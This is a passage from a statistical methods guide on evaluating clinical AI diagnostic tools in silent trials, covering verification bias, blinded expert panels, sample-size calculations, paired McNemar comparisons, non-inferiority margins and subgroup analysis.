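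The 75% is a measure of agreement. FDA's *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* (2007) recommends calling it "positive percent agreement" when the comparison is with something other than a reference standard. The figure can also change from one hospital to another because it depends on the mix of patients. In a hypothetical FDA example, quadrupling the number of healthy patients lowers the positive percent agreement from 91% to 77%, even though both tests' accuracy stays the same.

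In the third row, the team gives a definitive test to everyone flagged by the clinicians or the model, and assumes that the rest are healthy. The 50 extra patients now count in the model's favour. But the 30 patients whom neither found are counted as healthy, so the team divides by 170 instead of 200 and both sensitivities are too high. This is verification bias, which arises when the chance of receiving the reference standard depends on a test result or a clinician's suspicion.

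The ratio between the two sensitivities is still correct because both have the same wrong denominator:

(140 ÷ 170) ÷ (120 ÷ 170) = 140 ÷ 120 = 1.17

(140 ÷ 200) ÷ (120 ÷ 200) = 140 ÷ 120 = 1.17

The team can therefore say that the model found 17% more cases than the clinicians, even without knowing how many cases both missed. The PPVs are also correct, because they are calculated only from flagged patients. The specificities barely change, because 30 patients are a small fraction of 9,800.

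The ratio is reliable only if the team checks every flag equally well, whether the model or a clinician raised it. Suppose doctors are reluctant to order a test because an unproven model flagged a patient, and only 30 of the 50 patients found by the model alone are tested. The model then has 120 confirmed cases, the same as the clinicians, and its advantage disappears. The Stockholm breast-screening study had a similar problem because the radiologists were more willing to dismiss the AI's flags than a colleague's.

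The same difficulty affects the pooled results of Sossavi and colleagues, who found that screening with AI support detected 1.01 times as many cancers as two radiologists (95% confidence interval 0.96 to 1.07). This ratio is a sensible measure when nobody knows how many cancers both methods missed. But the pooled figure includes the simulations described earlier, in which a cancer that only the AI noticed might not count.

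The argument does not extend to the AUROC either. *Reducing decision errors in the paired comparison of the diagnostic accuracy* (Ringham, Alonzo and colleagues, 2014) simulated a screening study of 50,000 people who all took two tests. Only people with a high score on either test, or with later symptoms, received the definitive test. The first test was better, with a true AUROC of 0.78 against 0.74, but the simulation used cut-offs at which the second test sent far more of the patients with disease for confirmation. On average, the second test then looked better, because most of the confirmed cases had scored high on it. In the 10,000-patient example, 140 of the 170 confirmed cases have a model score above the cut-off, so the model's AUROC would be too high as well.

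### Checking patients whom nobody flagged

A ratio of 1.17 could come from sensitivities of 70% and 60%, or from 35% and 30%. To learn how many patients the AI and the staff both miss, the team has to check some of the 8,500 whom neither flagged.

Suppose it chooses 850 of them at random, or 10%, and finds out whether each has the disease. Each missed patient in the sample stands for ten in the whole group. If the team finds *k* such patients, it estimates the model's sensitivity as:

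140 ÷ (170 + 10 × *k*)

Since 30 of the 8,500 have the disease, the sample should contain three, which would give the right answer, 70%. But it may easily contain one or six.

| Missed patients in the sample | Estimated total with the disease | Model's sensitivity | Clinicians' sensitivity | Chance of this result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 170 | 82% | 71% | 4% |
| 1 | 180 | 78% | 67% | 14% |
| 3 | 200 | 70% | 60% | 24% |
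| 6 | 230 | 61% | 52% | 5% |

About one time in four, the team will find fewer than two missed patients or more than five. A handful of patients can therefore shift the estimate of the model's sensitivity by 17 percentage points or more, even in a study of 10,000.

Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, illustrate this problem with a hypothetical 500 people who have a scan for cancer. Of the 400 with normal scans, 40 have a biopsy anyway, and five of those have cancer. The standard correction assumes that the other 360 have cancer at the same rate, which gives the scan a sensitivity of 57%. If the biopsies had found two cancers instead of five, the sensitivity would have been 77%, and with one it would have been 87%.

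Cronin and Vickers simulated 5,000 patients, a tenth of whom had the disease, and a test with a true AUROC of 0.75. They kept the true diagnosis for only about 10% of patients, mostly those with high scores, then corrected the AUROC for the missing diagnoses and repeated the simulation. In the first five runs, the number of diseased patients found among those with below-average scores ranged from none to four, and the corrected AUROC ranged from 0.550 to 0.852. Over 2,000 runs, the average was close to the true value, but 95% of the estimates fell between 0.577 and 0.860. Cronin and Vickers calculated that the study was about as precise as one with only 100 patients, all of whose diagnoses were checked.

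The number of missed cases found matters more than the number of patients checked. When Cronin and Vickers had 60% of the patients checked, the estimates were much tighter, ranging from 0.713 to 0.786. When they checked 60% again but chose almost nobody with a low score, the range widened again to 0.552 to 0.819. They found the same pattern in published work. A study of a self-collected swab test for cervical cancer found no missed cases and reported a corrected sensitivity of 100%. Finding one missed case would have reduced that to 70%. A study of heart scans found 32 missed cases and had a sensitivity of 65%. Finding 25 or 40 instead would have changed the sensitivity only to 68% or 62%.

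In the 10,000-patient example, the team could find all 30 missed cases only by checking all 8,500 patients, which is feasible if a registry or a cheap blood test covers everyone. Otherwise, it can sample more heavily where missed cases are likely. Suppose 2,000 of the 8,500 had model scores just below the cut-off. The team could check 450 of these and 400 of the other 6,500. Each case found would then count as about four in the first group and about 16 in the second. This usually finds more cases for the same effort than sampling everyone at the same rate, but the estimate is still fragile because a single case found in the second group adds about 16 to the estimated total.

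The team must choose the patients at random within each group. Patients who happened to have the definitive test for another reason are often people whom somebody was worried about, so using them instead would bring the bias back. If the sample turns up a patient who needs treatment, the team should tell the treating doctor. The ratio of the two sensitivities doesn't depend on the sample, so it makes a better main result than either sensitivity alone, which the team can report as a range.

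### Why re-judging only the disagreements misleads

Expert time is expensive, and the AI and the clinicians agree on most patients. Many teams therefore send experts only the cases where the two disagree, correct any mistakes the experts find, and assume that all other patients were judged correctly. The FDA calls this discrepant resolution and advises against using it to calculate sensitivity, specificity or agreement.

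Its guidance includes a made-up study of 220 patients in which a new test and an imperfect older test agree on 211 patients and disagree on nine. The investigators give the nine a definitive test, which shows that the new test was right about eight of them. If they correct the older test's eight mistakes, agreement between the two tests rises from 95.9% to 99.5%, and the new test seems to have a sensitivity of 98%. Its true sensitivity is 86%, because both tests were wrong about seven of the 211 patients, including six whose disease they missed, and the investigators never gave those patients the definitive test.

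Corrections of this kind can only improve the new test's apparent performance or leave it unchanged, because only the disagreements are rechecked, and rechecking can turn them into agreements. The FDA points out that even settling the disagreements by coin toss would raise the apparent agreement.

In the 10,000-patient example, the method would also distort the ratio of the two sensitivities. The experts would never review the 40 healthy patients flagged by both the clinicians and the model, so these patients would count as cases that both had correctly detected, bringing the total to 210. The clinicians' sensitivity would come out at 76% and the model's at 86%, a ratio of 1.13 instead of 1.17.

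Experts who review only the disagreements can learn whether the clinicians or the model were right more often in those cases, but the overall count can mislead. The clinicians would be right in 960 of the 1,370 disagreements, mainly because the model raised many false alarms. Among the 80 disagreements about patients who had the disease, however, the model would be right 50 times.

*Large Language Models for Accurate Medical Chart Abstraction* (2026) evaluated a tool that extracts facts from stroke patients' records. For each of eight clinical variables, two senior stroke physicians and four medical students reviewed 20 disagreements between the AI and non-expert staff and decided which label was right. This helps decide whom to trust when the two differ, but it cannot show how often both copied the same wrong fact from a misleading note.

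*Multicenter evaluation of the BIOFIRE Joint Infection Panel*, a study of a test for infected joints, handled its disagreements better. The researchers investigated them with additional tests and reported the findings, but calculated the test's performance from the original results.

A team that wants valid sensitivities can check all the disagreements and a random sample of the agreements, then weight each sampled patient by the number of patients they represent. In the example, it might check all 1,370 disagreements, 65 of the 130 patients whom both sides flagged, and 850 of the 8,500 whom neither did. The 65 would each count twice and the 850 ten times. The FDA accepts this design when the experts or tests that settle the cases are a true reference standard, and recommends consulting a statistician because the usual formulas give the wrong answer. *Some issues in resolution using an imperfect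 gold standard* proposes a way to calculate the estimates and their confidence intervals. However, in *Diagnostic test evaluation methodology*, Umemneku Chikere, Wilson and colleagues (2019) call for further research into whether sampling the agreements removes enough of the bias. Sampling also cannot overcome the shortage of missed cases that Cronin and Vickers described.

Statisticians can also estimate accuracy without a reference standard by using latent class models to infer the true diagnosis from the pattern of agreement between several tests. The FDA and Umemneku Chikere and colleagues warn that different models can fit the same data equally well but give different estimates of sensitivity. A hospital should therefore not rely on a latent class model to decide whether to switch on a tool.

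### Running a blinded expert panel

Researchers run panels in different ways. *Expert panel as reference standard procedure in diagnostic accuracy studies* (2025) reviewed 318 studies. The typical panel had three members. In 33% of the studies, the experts judged each case separately and the researchers combined their votes. In 27%, the experts discussed every case together. In another 11%, they judged separately and discussed only their disagreements, and in 8%, disagreements went to an additional expert. The rest did not make their method clear. In 18% of the studies, the panel saw the result of the test it was helping to evaluate.

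Showing the panel that result might lead to a better diagnosis, since it is one more piece of information. But experts may give it too much weight, and the test then helps to mark its own work. The review recommends withholding it. In a paired study, the same reasoning applies to the clinicians' judgement, since the study is testing the clinicians too. A workable procedure is:

1. Define the condition, the moment at which it must have been present, and how to count cases that the experts cannot decide.
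2. Recruit experts who did not treat the patients, preferably from another hospital.
3. Ask a coordinator outside the panel to prepare the files, removing the AI's output and anything that reveals the clinicians' opinion, such as the working diagnosis or the urgency marked on a request form.
4. Mix the files, so that the experts cannot tell whether the AI, the clinicians, both or neither flagged a patient.
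5. Have each expert judge alone, choosing present, absent or undecidable, and record how certain they are.
6. Settle disagreements by a rule fixed in advance, and keep the original votes.
7. Lock the verdicts before anyone links them to the AI's and the clinicians' answers.

The third step is the hardest because treatment reveals what the clinicians thought. A panel that sees a course of antibiotics will know that somebody suspected infection, but the patient's rapid recovery on them is also evidence that the infection was real. The panel can give one verdict without the treatment records, lock it, and then give a second with them. If the two sets of verdicts lead to different conclusions about the AI, the team should report both.

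The experts also need to know which question they are answering. They may use a blood culture that came back two days later to decide whether a patient had sepsis at noon, but not to decide whether anyone could have recognised it at noon. *When Clinical Judgment Becomes a Predictive Shortcut* (2026) covers the second question, and its checklist includes showing reviewers only the records available at the time and explaining how later records were kept out. It also recommends mixing patients who later had the outcome with patients who did not, because reviewers who know a patient's outcome tend to find the early signs obvious.

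*Eustachian tube dysfunction*, a study of tests for a middle-ear disorder, split six experts into two panels of three to share the work. Each panel judged a similar mix of patients from one-page summaries, and 20 patients went to both panels so that the researchers could see whether the panels agreed. The summaries left out the results of the tests under study, except tympanometry, which ear specialists already use routinely. Including those results may have made the study's figures for tympanometry too favourable.

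Even with such sharing, the 2,285 files in the sampling plan above would take three experts about 570 hours in total, if each spent five minutes per file. A team can reduce this by accepting a definitive laboratory result if every patient has one, or by sending the panel a random sample of the flags that look false and weighting them accordingly. It shouldn't drop the cases on which the experts disagree. These are usually the hardest patients, and the 2025 review strongly recommends against excluding them because doing so makes the AI look more accurate than it is.

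If the AI is a language model, the team must also decide whether each free-text answer matches the truth. It's best for a separate group to do this after the panel has locked its verdicts. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, three adjudicators received the physicians' diagnoses, the AI's suggestions and the correct answers, but no data showing whether the physician had seen the AI's suggestion. The AI also produced suggestions in the background for consultations without AI help, so a missing suggestion could not reveal which group a consultation belonged to.

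Such precautions can fail. *A Self-Controlled Benchmark of Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Large Language Models* compared a model that looked up clinical guidelines with one that did not. The researchers deleted all the citations, but their three experts still guessed correctly in 98.5% of 1,498 attempts whether an answer had used the guidelines. The researchers concluded that blinding had failed and relied mainly on measures that did not depend on the raters. Short, standardised reports are easier to disguise. In *Deep learning approach for screening neonatal cerebral lesions on ultrasound in China*, senior radiologists tried to tell whether findings came from an AI or a junior colleague. They were right in 27% of cases, wrong in 25% and unsure in the rest. If the panel decides the diagnosis without seeing either side's answer, a recognisable style can affect only how the panel matches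 the answers to that diagnosis.

### When the reference standard favours the AI

An AI may also look more accurate than it is because the reference standard has the same biases. Baltay, Ilcsik and Borbély (2026), in *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation*, asked 51 Hungarian high-school students to judge whether 50 knee X-rays showed osteoarthritis. Each student did this twice, at least 28 days apart, once alone and once with a deliberately imperfect AI. The researchers had trained the AI on labels from the public repository that supplied the X-rays.

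The students' answers matched those labels 60.4% of the time without the AI and 65.3% of the time with it (p = 0.002). The researchers then had one radiologist and two radiology residents grade the X-rays again, without seeing the labels or anyone's answers. This panel judged 23 of the 50 X-rays indeterminate. On the other 27, the students scored 78.4% without the AI and 80.8% with it, and the difference was not statistically significant in the main analysis (p = 0.178).

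Most of the original benefit came from the 23 indeterminate X-rays, which the panel could not decide. Seeing the AI's answer raised the students' accuracy against the repository's labels by 7.7 percentage points on those images and by 2.5 on the rest. On the indeterminate images, the AI had moved the students towards the repository's way of labelling. The gain was also not significant when the researchers kept all 50 images and counted the indeterminate ones either as healthy or as diseased.

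The panel's grades aren't necessarily right. Its members agreed only slightly on the five-grade scale (kappa 0.181), and they graded the knees as more diseased on average than the repository did, which may be a difference in habit. They settled disagreements by discussion, and sometimes gave different final grades to X-rays with identical initial votes. Of the 27 remaining images, 21 showed disease, so a student who called every knee diseased would have scored 78%. The AI may still have helped, since a second analysis found a small gain on those images from just before to just after the students saw the AI's answers (p = 0.046). The study shows that the measured benefit depends on the reference standard, but it doesn't establish how much the AI helped, and students may not respond to an AI as doctors do.

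*Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025) found something similar when people marked brief awakenings in sleep recordings. AI assistance improved their agreement with the clinical scoring standard on which the AI had been trained, but not with a consensus of experts who scored in different ways. If a hospital has adopted that standard, closer agreement with it may be a real gain. Otherwise, staff may only be learning the AI developer's conventions.

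A silent trial can overstate a model's accuracy even though no clinician sees the output. If a vendor trained a sepsis model on billing codes and the hospital uses billing codes as the reference standard, the model will be scored as correct whenever it matches the code, even if the code is wrong. The team should ask the vendor how it labelled the training data and choose a different reference standard where it can. It should also score the model's stored answers twice, counting patients whose true status can't be determined first as ill and then as healthy, so that readers can see whether the result depends on them.

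## How many patients, how long, and how to analyse the results

Once the team has decided how to determine whether each patient has the condition, it can work out how long the run must last. If the condition is uncommon, the run often needs to last most of a year, because sensitivity is measured only in patients who have it, and they arrive slowly.

### How long it takes to measure sensitivity

Suppose a hospital expects a tool to have a sensitivity of 80% and wants to measure it to within five percentage points either way. If *n* patients have the condition and the tool finds a share *p* of them, the 95% confidence interval extends on each side by roughly:

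1.96 × √(*p* × (1 − *p*) ÷ *n*)

Setting this to 0.05 and solving for *n* gives:

*n* = 0.8 × 0.2 × (1.96 ÷ 0.05)² = 246 patients with the condition

If 2% of patients have the condition, the team needs 246 ÷ 0.02 = 12,300 patients. A department that sees 60 eligible patients a day will take 205 days to reach that number.

*Extended sample size calculations for evaluation of prediction models* (Whittle, Ensor and colleagues, 2025) gives this formula, along with versions for specificity and PPV. It suggests a 95% interval no wider than 0.1, which matches the five points either way used here. *powerROC* (2025), an online calculator, recommends the same width for the AUROC. At 2% prevalence and 60 patients a day, the time needed differs greatly between measures.

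| Measure | Expected value and 95% interval | Patients | With the condition | Days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specificity | 90% (85% to 95%) | 142 | 3 | 3 |
| PPV | 14% (9% to 19%) | 1,632 | 33 | 28 |
| AUROC | 0.85 (0.80 to 0.90) | 2,950 | 59 | 50 |
| Observed cases ÷ predicted cases | 1.0 (0.82 to 1.22) | 4,900 | 98 | 82 |
| Sensitivity | 80% (75% to 85%) | 12,300 | 246 | 205 |

A team that stops after a month will therefore have a reasonable estimate of PPV but a poor one of sensitivity. With about 36 cases, the 95% confidence interval around a sensitivity of 80% would run from 67% to 93%.

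When the condition is rare, a margin of error of five percentage points either way is too wide for specificity. Among 1,000 patients, a specificity of 85% means 147 false alarms and one of 95% means 49, a difference that could decide whether a ward can cope with the tool. Narrowing the margin to one point either way takes about 3,530 patients, or 59 days.

These figures assume complete data. Riley, Snell and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 3)*, recommend enlarging the sample to allow for missing scores or outcomes. If the team expects 5% of patients to have missing data, it needs about 12,950 patients and 216 days.

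The assumed prevalence may also be wrong. If only 1.5% of patients have the condition, 205 days will produce about 185 cases, and the margin will be 5.8 points. *Bayesian sample size calculations for external validation studies of risk prediction models* (2025) deals with this by treating the assumed values as uncertain. A simpler precaution is to end the run at the planned number of cases or on a latest date fixed in advance, whichever comes first. The run may also miss seasonal illness. A 205-day run that starts in March in London will end in September, so a tool for reading chest X-rays would not be tested on winter pneumonia.

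### Tools that predict a risk

If staff will act on the predicted risk itself, and not just on a flag, the team also has to measure calibration precisely. One useful measure is the calibration slope, which is 1 when the predictions are spread out correctly and below 1 when high predictions are too high and low predictions are too low.

A common rule of thumb is to include at least 100 patients with the outcome and 100 without. Riley and colleagues argue that no single number suits every model, using the example of a model that predicts which Covid-19 inpatients will deteriorate. They simulated 100 studies of 100 patients each, in which the model was perfectly calibrated. Among patients with a predicted risk of 90%, the observed share who deteriorated still ranged from about 60% to 100% across studies.

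Their alternative is to calculate a separate sample size for each of four measures and use the largest. For the Covid-19 model, with 43% of patients expected to deteriorate, the results were:

- 423 patients for the ratio of observed to predicted cases
- 347 for the AUROC
- 407 for net benefit, which weighs correct flags against false alarms, at a risk threshold of 30%
- 949 for the calibration slope

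The study therefore needed 949 patients, 408 of whom were expected to deteriorate. Riley and colleagues also found that a tighter target for the slope would have required 2,137 patients but made the calibration curves only slightly steadier. Whittle and colleagues used the same model and found that estimating sensitivity, specificity and the predictive values at a threshold of 10% needed at most 933 patients. They expect the calibration slope to determine the sample size in most studies, though it may not when the condition is rare and the hospital wants a precise estimate of sensitivity.

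These calculations need an expected AUROC and an expected spread of predicted risks. Riley and colleagues suggest taking both from the study that developed the model, or running a pilot and including its patients in the final sample. The first few weeks of a silent trial can serve as this pilot, since they will show how the scores are distributed among local patients. Riley and colleagues' free software, pmvalsampsize, does the calculations.

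### Serious failures that never appear

Some failures are so dangerous that the team hopes to see none, such as a language model recommending a drug to which the patient has a recorded allergy. If reviewers check 300 answers and find no such failure, the true rate could still be as high as about 1%, because at that rate the chance of seeing no failures in 300 answers is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. By the rule of three, when reviewers find no failures in *n* cases, the upper 95% limit on the failure rate is about 3 ÷ *n*.

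To bring the upper limit on the failure rate down to one in 1,000, reviewers would have to check 3,000 answers without finding a failure. If they find one failure in 300 answers, the upper limit rises to about 1.6%.

A case counts towards *n* only if the failure could have happened in it and somebody would have noticed. Twelve thousand stored answers that nobody has read don't show that the tool is safe, and answers about patients without allergies don't show that it handles allergies safely. Reviewers should therefore choose cases in which the failure is possible and check as many of them as they can.

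### Comparing the AI and the clinicians on the same patients

The earlier example of 10,000 patients included 200 with the disease. The clinicians found 120 of them and the model found 140. Both found 90, the model alone found 50, the clinicians alone found 30, and both missed 30. The question is whether the model's ten-point advantage in sensitivity could be due to chance.

The 90 patients whom both found and the 30 whom both missed can't help to answer it. If the model and the clinicians were equally sensitive, each of the other 80 patients would be as likely to fall on one side as the other, like the toss of a coin. McNemar's test measures how far the split is from even:

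(50 − 30)² ÷ (50 + 30) = 5.0

If the two were equally sensitive, a split at least this uneven would occur in about 1 in 40 studies (p ≈ 0.025). The test uses only the 80 disagreements, so the team can run it without knowing how many patients both sides missed, provided the team has checked every flag equally well.

The test comes in several versions, which can give different answers. Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, compared five of them in 9,595 scenarios with up to 100 pairs. The traditional exact test was too cautious. At a 5% significance level, it rarely found a false difference in more than 3% of studies, so it also misses more real differences. They recommend the mid-*p* version, which subtracts the probability of the observed split from the exact p-value. Its false-positive rate stayed below 5% in every scenario. In the example,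 the exact test gives 0.033 and the mid-*p* test gives 0.026.

A p-value does not show how large the difference is, so the team also needs an interval. With 200 diseased patients, the simplest formula for the difference in sensitivity gives:

(50 − 30) ÷ 200 ± 1.96 × √(50 + 30 − (50 − 30)² ÷ 200) ÷ 200 = 0.10 ± 0.087

The model's advantage is therefore somewhere between about 1 and 19 points, and an advantage at the low end would hardly justify buying the software. This formula works badly in small samples. *Alternative Confidence Interval Methods Used in the Diagnostic Accuracy Studies* (Erdoğan and Gülhan, 2016) describes several replacements, including one by Tango that performed well in simulations. In one of the paper's examples, only eight patients had the allergy under study, which is too few for any formula to give a useful estimate. One skin test appeared 12.5 points more sensitive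 than the other, but the interval ran from 10 points worse to 35 points better.

The ratio of the two sensitivities is 1.17, with an interval from 1.02 to 1.34. The team can report this ratio even if it does not know how many cases both sides missed.

The team should make the same comparison for patients without the disease. The model raised 970 false alarms among 9,800 such patients and the clinicians raised 400, so the model's specificity was 5.8 percentage points lower (5.1 to 6.5). The model found 20 more patients with the disease but raised 570 more false alarms, and no statistical test can determine whether that trade-off is worthwhile.

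### How overlap changes the number of patients

A paired comparison needs more patients when the AI and the clinicians find different cases. McCray, Titman and colleagues (2017), in *Sample size re-estimation in paired comparative diagnostic accuracy studies*, give a formula for the number of diseased patients required to show that one test is more sensitive than another:

*n* = ((1.96 + 0.84) ÷ ln *g*)² × ((*g* + 1) × *s* − 2*b*) ÷ (*g* × *s*²)

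Here *s* is the clinicians' sensitivity, *g* is the model's sensitivity divided by the clinicians', and *b* is the share of diseased patients whom both the clinicians and the model find. The 0.84 gives the study 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it is real. The table applies the formula to clinicians with a sensitivity of 60% and a model with 70%. The first two columns show three ways the disagreements among the 200 patients could be split without changing either sensitivity.

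| Found by model only | Found by clinicians only | McNemar statistic | p-value | Diseased patients needed for 80% power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 5 | 13.3 | 0.0003 | 118 |
| 50 | 30 | 5.0 | 0.025 | 315 |
| 80 | 60 | 2.9 | 0.09 | 551 |

The study with 200 diseased patients was therefore too small. If the true figures matched those in the middle row, it had only about a 60% chance of reaching significance. At 2% prevalence, a study would have to run for 263 days to include 315 diseased patients.

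A team rarely knows the overlap in advance. McCray and colleagues faced this problem in a study of whether adding a PET/CT scan to the usual tests would raise sensitivity for pancreatic cancer from 81% to 90%. The study needed between 186 and 598 patients, depending on the overlap. McCray and colleagues recommend estimating the overlap at a planned point partway through the study and then recalculating the sample size.

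### Showing that the AI is not much worse

A hospital may accept slightly lower sensitivity from an AI than from its clinicians if the software can replace one of two readers or sort normal scans at night. A non-inferiority study tests whether the AI is worse by more than an agreed amount, called the margin. If the margin is five percentage points, the whole confidence interval for the AI's sensitivity minus the clinicians' must lie above minus five.

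Failing to find a significant difference does not show that there is none, because a very small study will rarely detect a difference even if one exists. The results from the eight patients in the skin-test example show no significant difference, but they cannot rule out a large one.

The choice of non-inferiority margin can decide the result. In the Stockholm breast-screening study, the AI alone found 2% fewer cancers than two radiologists, with a confidence interval from 7% fewer to 4% more. The AI would therefore be non-inferior if a hospital accepted finding up to 10% fewer cancers, but not if it accepted only up to 5% fewer.

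*Evaluation of single-view contrast-enhanced mammography as novel reading strategy* tested whether radiologists could read one X-ray view of each breast instead of two. The researchers set a margin of 10 percentage points for the loss of sensitivity, and their only justification was that a larger loss would be unacceptable. They expected a sensitivity of 90% with two views and calculated that they needed 373 cases, including 112 cancers. A fall from 90% to 80% would double the number of missed cancers, from 10 in every 100 to 20. That may be tolerable in a feasibility study, but a hospital would need a better justification for the margin before changing its practice.

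A team can defend a margin by stating the number of patients it represents. With 246 cases, a five-point margin allows the AI to miss about 12 more than the clinicians. The protocol should state what would probably happen to those 12 patients and what the hospital gains in return, such as reports ready two hours sooner. Clinicians and patients from outside the project should agree to this trade-off before anyone sees the results.

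The margin must also be smaller than the contribution of whatever the AI replaces. Suppose a second radiologist raises the number of cancers found by 8%. With a margin of 10%, the hospital could replace that radiologist with software that never flags anything and still declare the new arrangement non-inferior.

The team also needs a margin for specificity, and the AI should have to pass both tests. *Efficient Noninferiority Testing Procedures for Simultaneously Assessing Sensitivity and Specificity* develops methods for testing the two together in a paired study. With five-point margins, the model in the 10,000-patient example would easily pass on sensitivity but fail on specificity, because the whole interval for its loss of specificity lies beyond five points. Requiring both also lowers the study's power. If each test has an 80% chance of success and the two are independent, the chance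 of passing both is 64%, so the team should plan for about 90% on each.

Careless data collection can help a poor tool pass a non-inferiority test. If the reference standard contains many random errors, both the AI and the clinicians will look worse, and the difference between them will usually shrink. A team that reports non-inferiority should therefore also report how often its experts disagreed about the correct answer.

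### Several scores for one patient

An early-warning tool may score the same patient every hour. Those scores resemble each other, so 1,000 scores from 250 patients contain less information than 1,000 scores from 1,000 patients. If each patient has *m* scores and the correlation between any two of them is *r*, the sample shrinks by a factor of:

1 + (*m* − 1) × *r*

With four scores per patient and a correlation of 0.5, the factor is 1 + 3 × 0.5 = 2.5, so the 1,000 scores carry about as much information as 400 independent ones. If the analysis treats all the scores as independent, its intervals will be too narrow by a factor of √2.5, or about 1.6.

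The simplest solution is to give each patient one result, such as whether the tool raised an alert before a fixed time. If the team wants to use every score, it can calculate the interval with a clustered bootstrap:

1. Draw patients at random from the study, allowing repeats, until the new sample has as many patients as the original.
2. Include all the scores of each patient drawn.
3. Calculate the sensitivity, or whatever else the team is estimating.
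4. Repeat this about 2,000 times and use the middle 95% of the results as the interval.

The same applies to any unit that contributes several results. *FOCUS* (2026), a study of AI for reading brain tissue during surgery, resampled whole slides. *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* resampled whole questions because several experts had judged answers to the same question. The Singapore chatbot study, which asked each of 80 questions three times, should also have resampled whole questions.

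### Clinicians differ from one another

In most hospitals, one clinician judges each case, so a study that compares the AI with "the clinicians" is comparing it with whoever was on duty. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (2026) reports how often 389 radiologists diagnosed a blood clot in the lung. The rate was 4.35% of scans for a radiologist at the 25th percentile and 12.5% at the 75th. Some of this gap comes from differences in their patients, and some from radiologists who read few scans, but the range is wide enough that a tool would probably look better against some radiologists than others.

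Adding patients does not remove this uncertainty. If sensitivity varies between clinicians with a standard deviation of 10 points, the average of four clinicians has a standard error of 10 ÷ √4 = 5 points. The interval then extends about 10 points on each side, even if each clinician reads 10,000 scans. With 25 clinicians, it extends about 4 points on each side.

A clinician's own answers also vary. *Bayesian Uncertainty Quantification of Breast-Cancer Pathology AI Agreement* (2026) compared five pathology readers under two sets of conditions with one AI, whose answers never changed. In 1,018 of 5,188 paired judgements (about 20%), the reader agreed with the AI under one set of conditions but not the other.

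A team with only one reader per case should spread the cases over as many clinicians as possible and compare each clinician with the AI on that clinician's own cases. Otherwise, a clinician who happened to see difficult patients will look like a poor clinician. *Evaluating the resolution of AI-based accelerated MR reconstruction* (2026) used a one-reader-per-case design to compare software with human readers. The researchers used a pilot study to estimate how far the software's scores differed from the readers', and calculated that four readers would need about 630 cases between them for each test. They chose 640, or 160 per reader.

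If the hospital wants to know how the AI compares with all its staff, including those who did not take part, the bootstrap should resample clinicians as well as patients. With fewer than about ten clinicians, the team should limit its conclusion to those who took part. The team can measure how much these clinicians differ from one another by having a few hundred cases read a second time.

### Subgroups too small to judge

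A run with 246 cases is large enough to measure overall sensitivity but not sensitivity in each group of patients. A group that makes up a tenth of the patients will have about 25 cases, and the confidence interval for its sensitivity will extend 16 points on each side. Measuring that group's sensitivity to within five points would take ten times as long, or more than five years.

The usual confidence interval formula fails when a small group has a perfect result. If the tool finds six out of six cases, the number the SickKids study had among girls, the formula gives an interval from 100% to 100%, while an exact calculation gives a lower limit of 54%. For small samples, Whittle and colleagues suggest a better approximation, the Agresti–Coull interval, which adds two successes and two failures before calculating.

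"No difference found" is therefore a misleading conclusion for a small group. *RISED* (Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues, 2026), a framework for testing clinical AI before use, instead returns "pass", "fail" or "inconclusive" for each requirement, depending on where the confidence interval lies. If a silent trial is inconclusive for a group, the hospital should keep measuring that group after launch, or pool its data with other hospitals, rather than assume that the tool is fair.

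Testing many groups raises the risk of false alarms. If the tool works equally well in all of them, 20 independent tests at the 5% level have a 64% chance of producing at least one. *RISED* uses the Holm–Bonferroni method, which orders the p-values from smallest to largest, compares the first with 0.05 ÷ 20, the second with 0.05 ÷ 19 and so on, and stops at the first one above its threshold. *FOCUS* compares the AI with several readers using the less strict Benjamini–Hochberg method, which limits the expected share of false findings among those declared significant.

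Corrections like these make it harder to detect a group that the tool harms. A team should name a few groups in the protocol, report all their results with intervals, and investigate any large gap even if it is not significant after correction. Reading the records of patients the tool missed will often reveal more than another statistical test.

### Looking at the results early

If researchers test the main comparison at five evenly spaced points during a study and stop as soon as p falls below 0.05, the chance of declaring a difference that doesn't exist rises from 5% to about 14%.

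A team that may want to stop early should fix the number of looks at the data in advance and use stricter significance thresholds. One simple rule is to stop for a difference at an interim look only if p is below 0.001, and to test at nearly the full 5% level at the end. If the team instead uses the same threshold at each of five looks, p must be below about 0.016.

Some early looks need no such correction. The team can check every day whether the software is running, and can stop at any time if the tool is plainly failing, because stopping for that reason cannot lead to adopting a bad tool. Safety reviews under the unblinding rule should also continue throughout.

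The sample size can also be recalculated from interim data. In the pancreatic cancer study, McCray and colleagues looked at the data after 187 patients and found that the two sets of tests overlapped considerably. Putting the observed overlap straight into the formula would have reduced the required sample from 598 patients to 242. They advise against this because the overlap in a small sample is uncertain. If the observed overlap had been 86%, the formula would have given a sample of minus 22 patients. Their method instead estimates the overlap from all the interim data, considering only values compatible with the sensitivities that the study set out to detect. In their simulations, the rate of false findings remained stable.

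The sample size can also be re-estimated without revealing whether the model or the clinicians are ahead. *Blinded sample size re-estimation in a comparative diagnostic accuracy study* bases the calculation on the share of patients on whom the two tests disagree. With sensitivities of 60% and 70%, that share should lie between 10%, if the model finds every patient the clinicians find, and 46%, if the two make their mistakes independently. In the 200-patient example it was 40%. An analyst can report that percentage without telling the rest of the team whether the 80 disagreements favoured the model.

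### A tuned threshold needs new patients

Many teams use a silent run to choose the cut-off. They can't then use the same patients to measure how well that cut-off works.

Suppose the run includes 100 patients with the condition, and the team sets the cut-off so that the tool flags 90 of them. Sensitivity in these patients is 90% by design, so the figure does not show how sensitive the tool will be in future patients. A different 100 patients would have led to a different cut-off, and the chosen one could have a sensitivity of anywhere from about 82% to 94% in a very large number of new patients of the same kind.

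The error becomes one-sided when the team tries many cut-offs and keeps whichever scores best, because some score well partly by luck and picking the best score favours those. In a 2024 preprint, Whittle and colleagues warn that cut-offs chosen on purely statistical grounds vary from sample to sample. They recommend choosing a range of acceptable cut-offs on clinical grounds.

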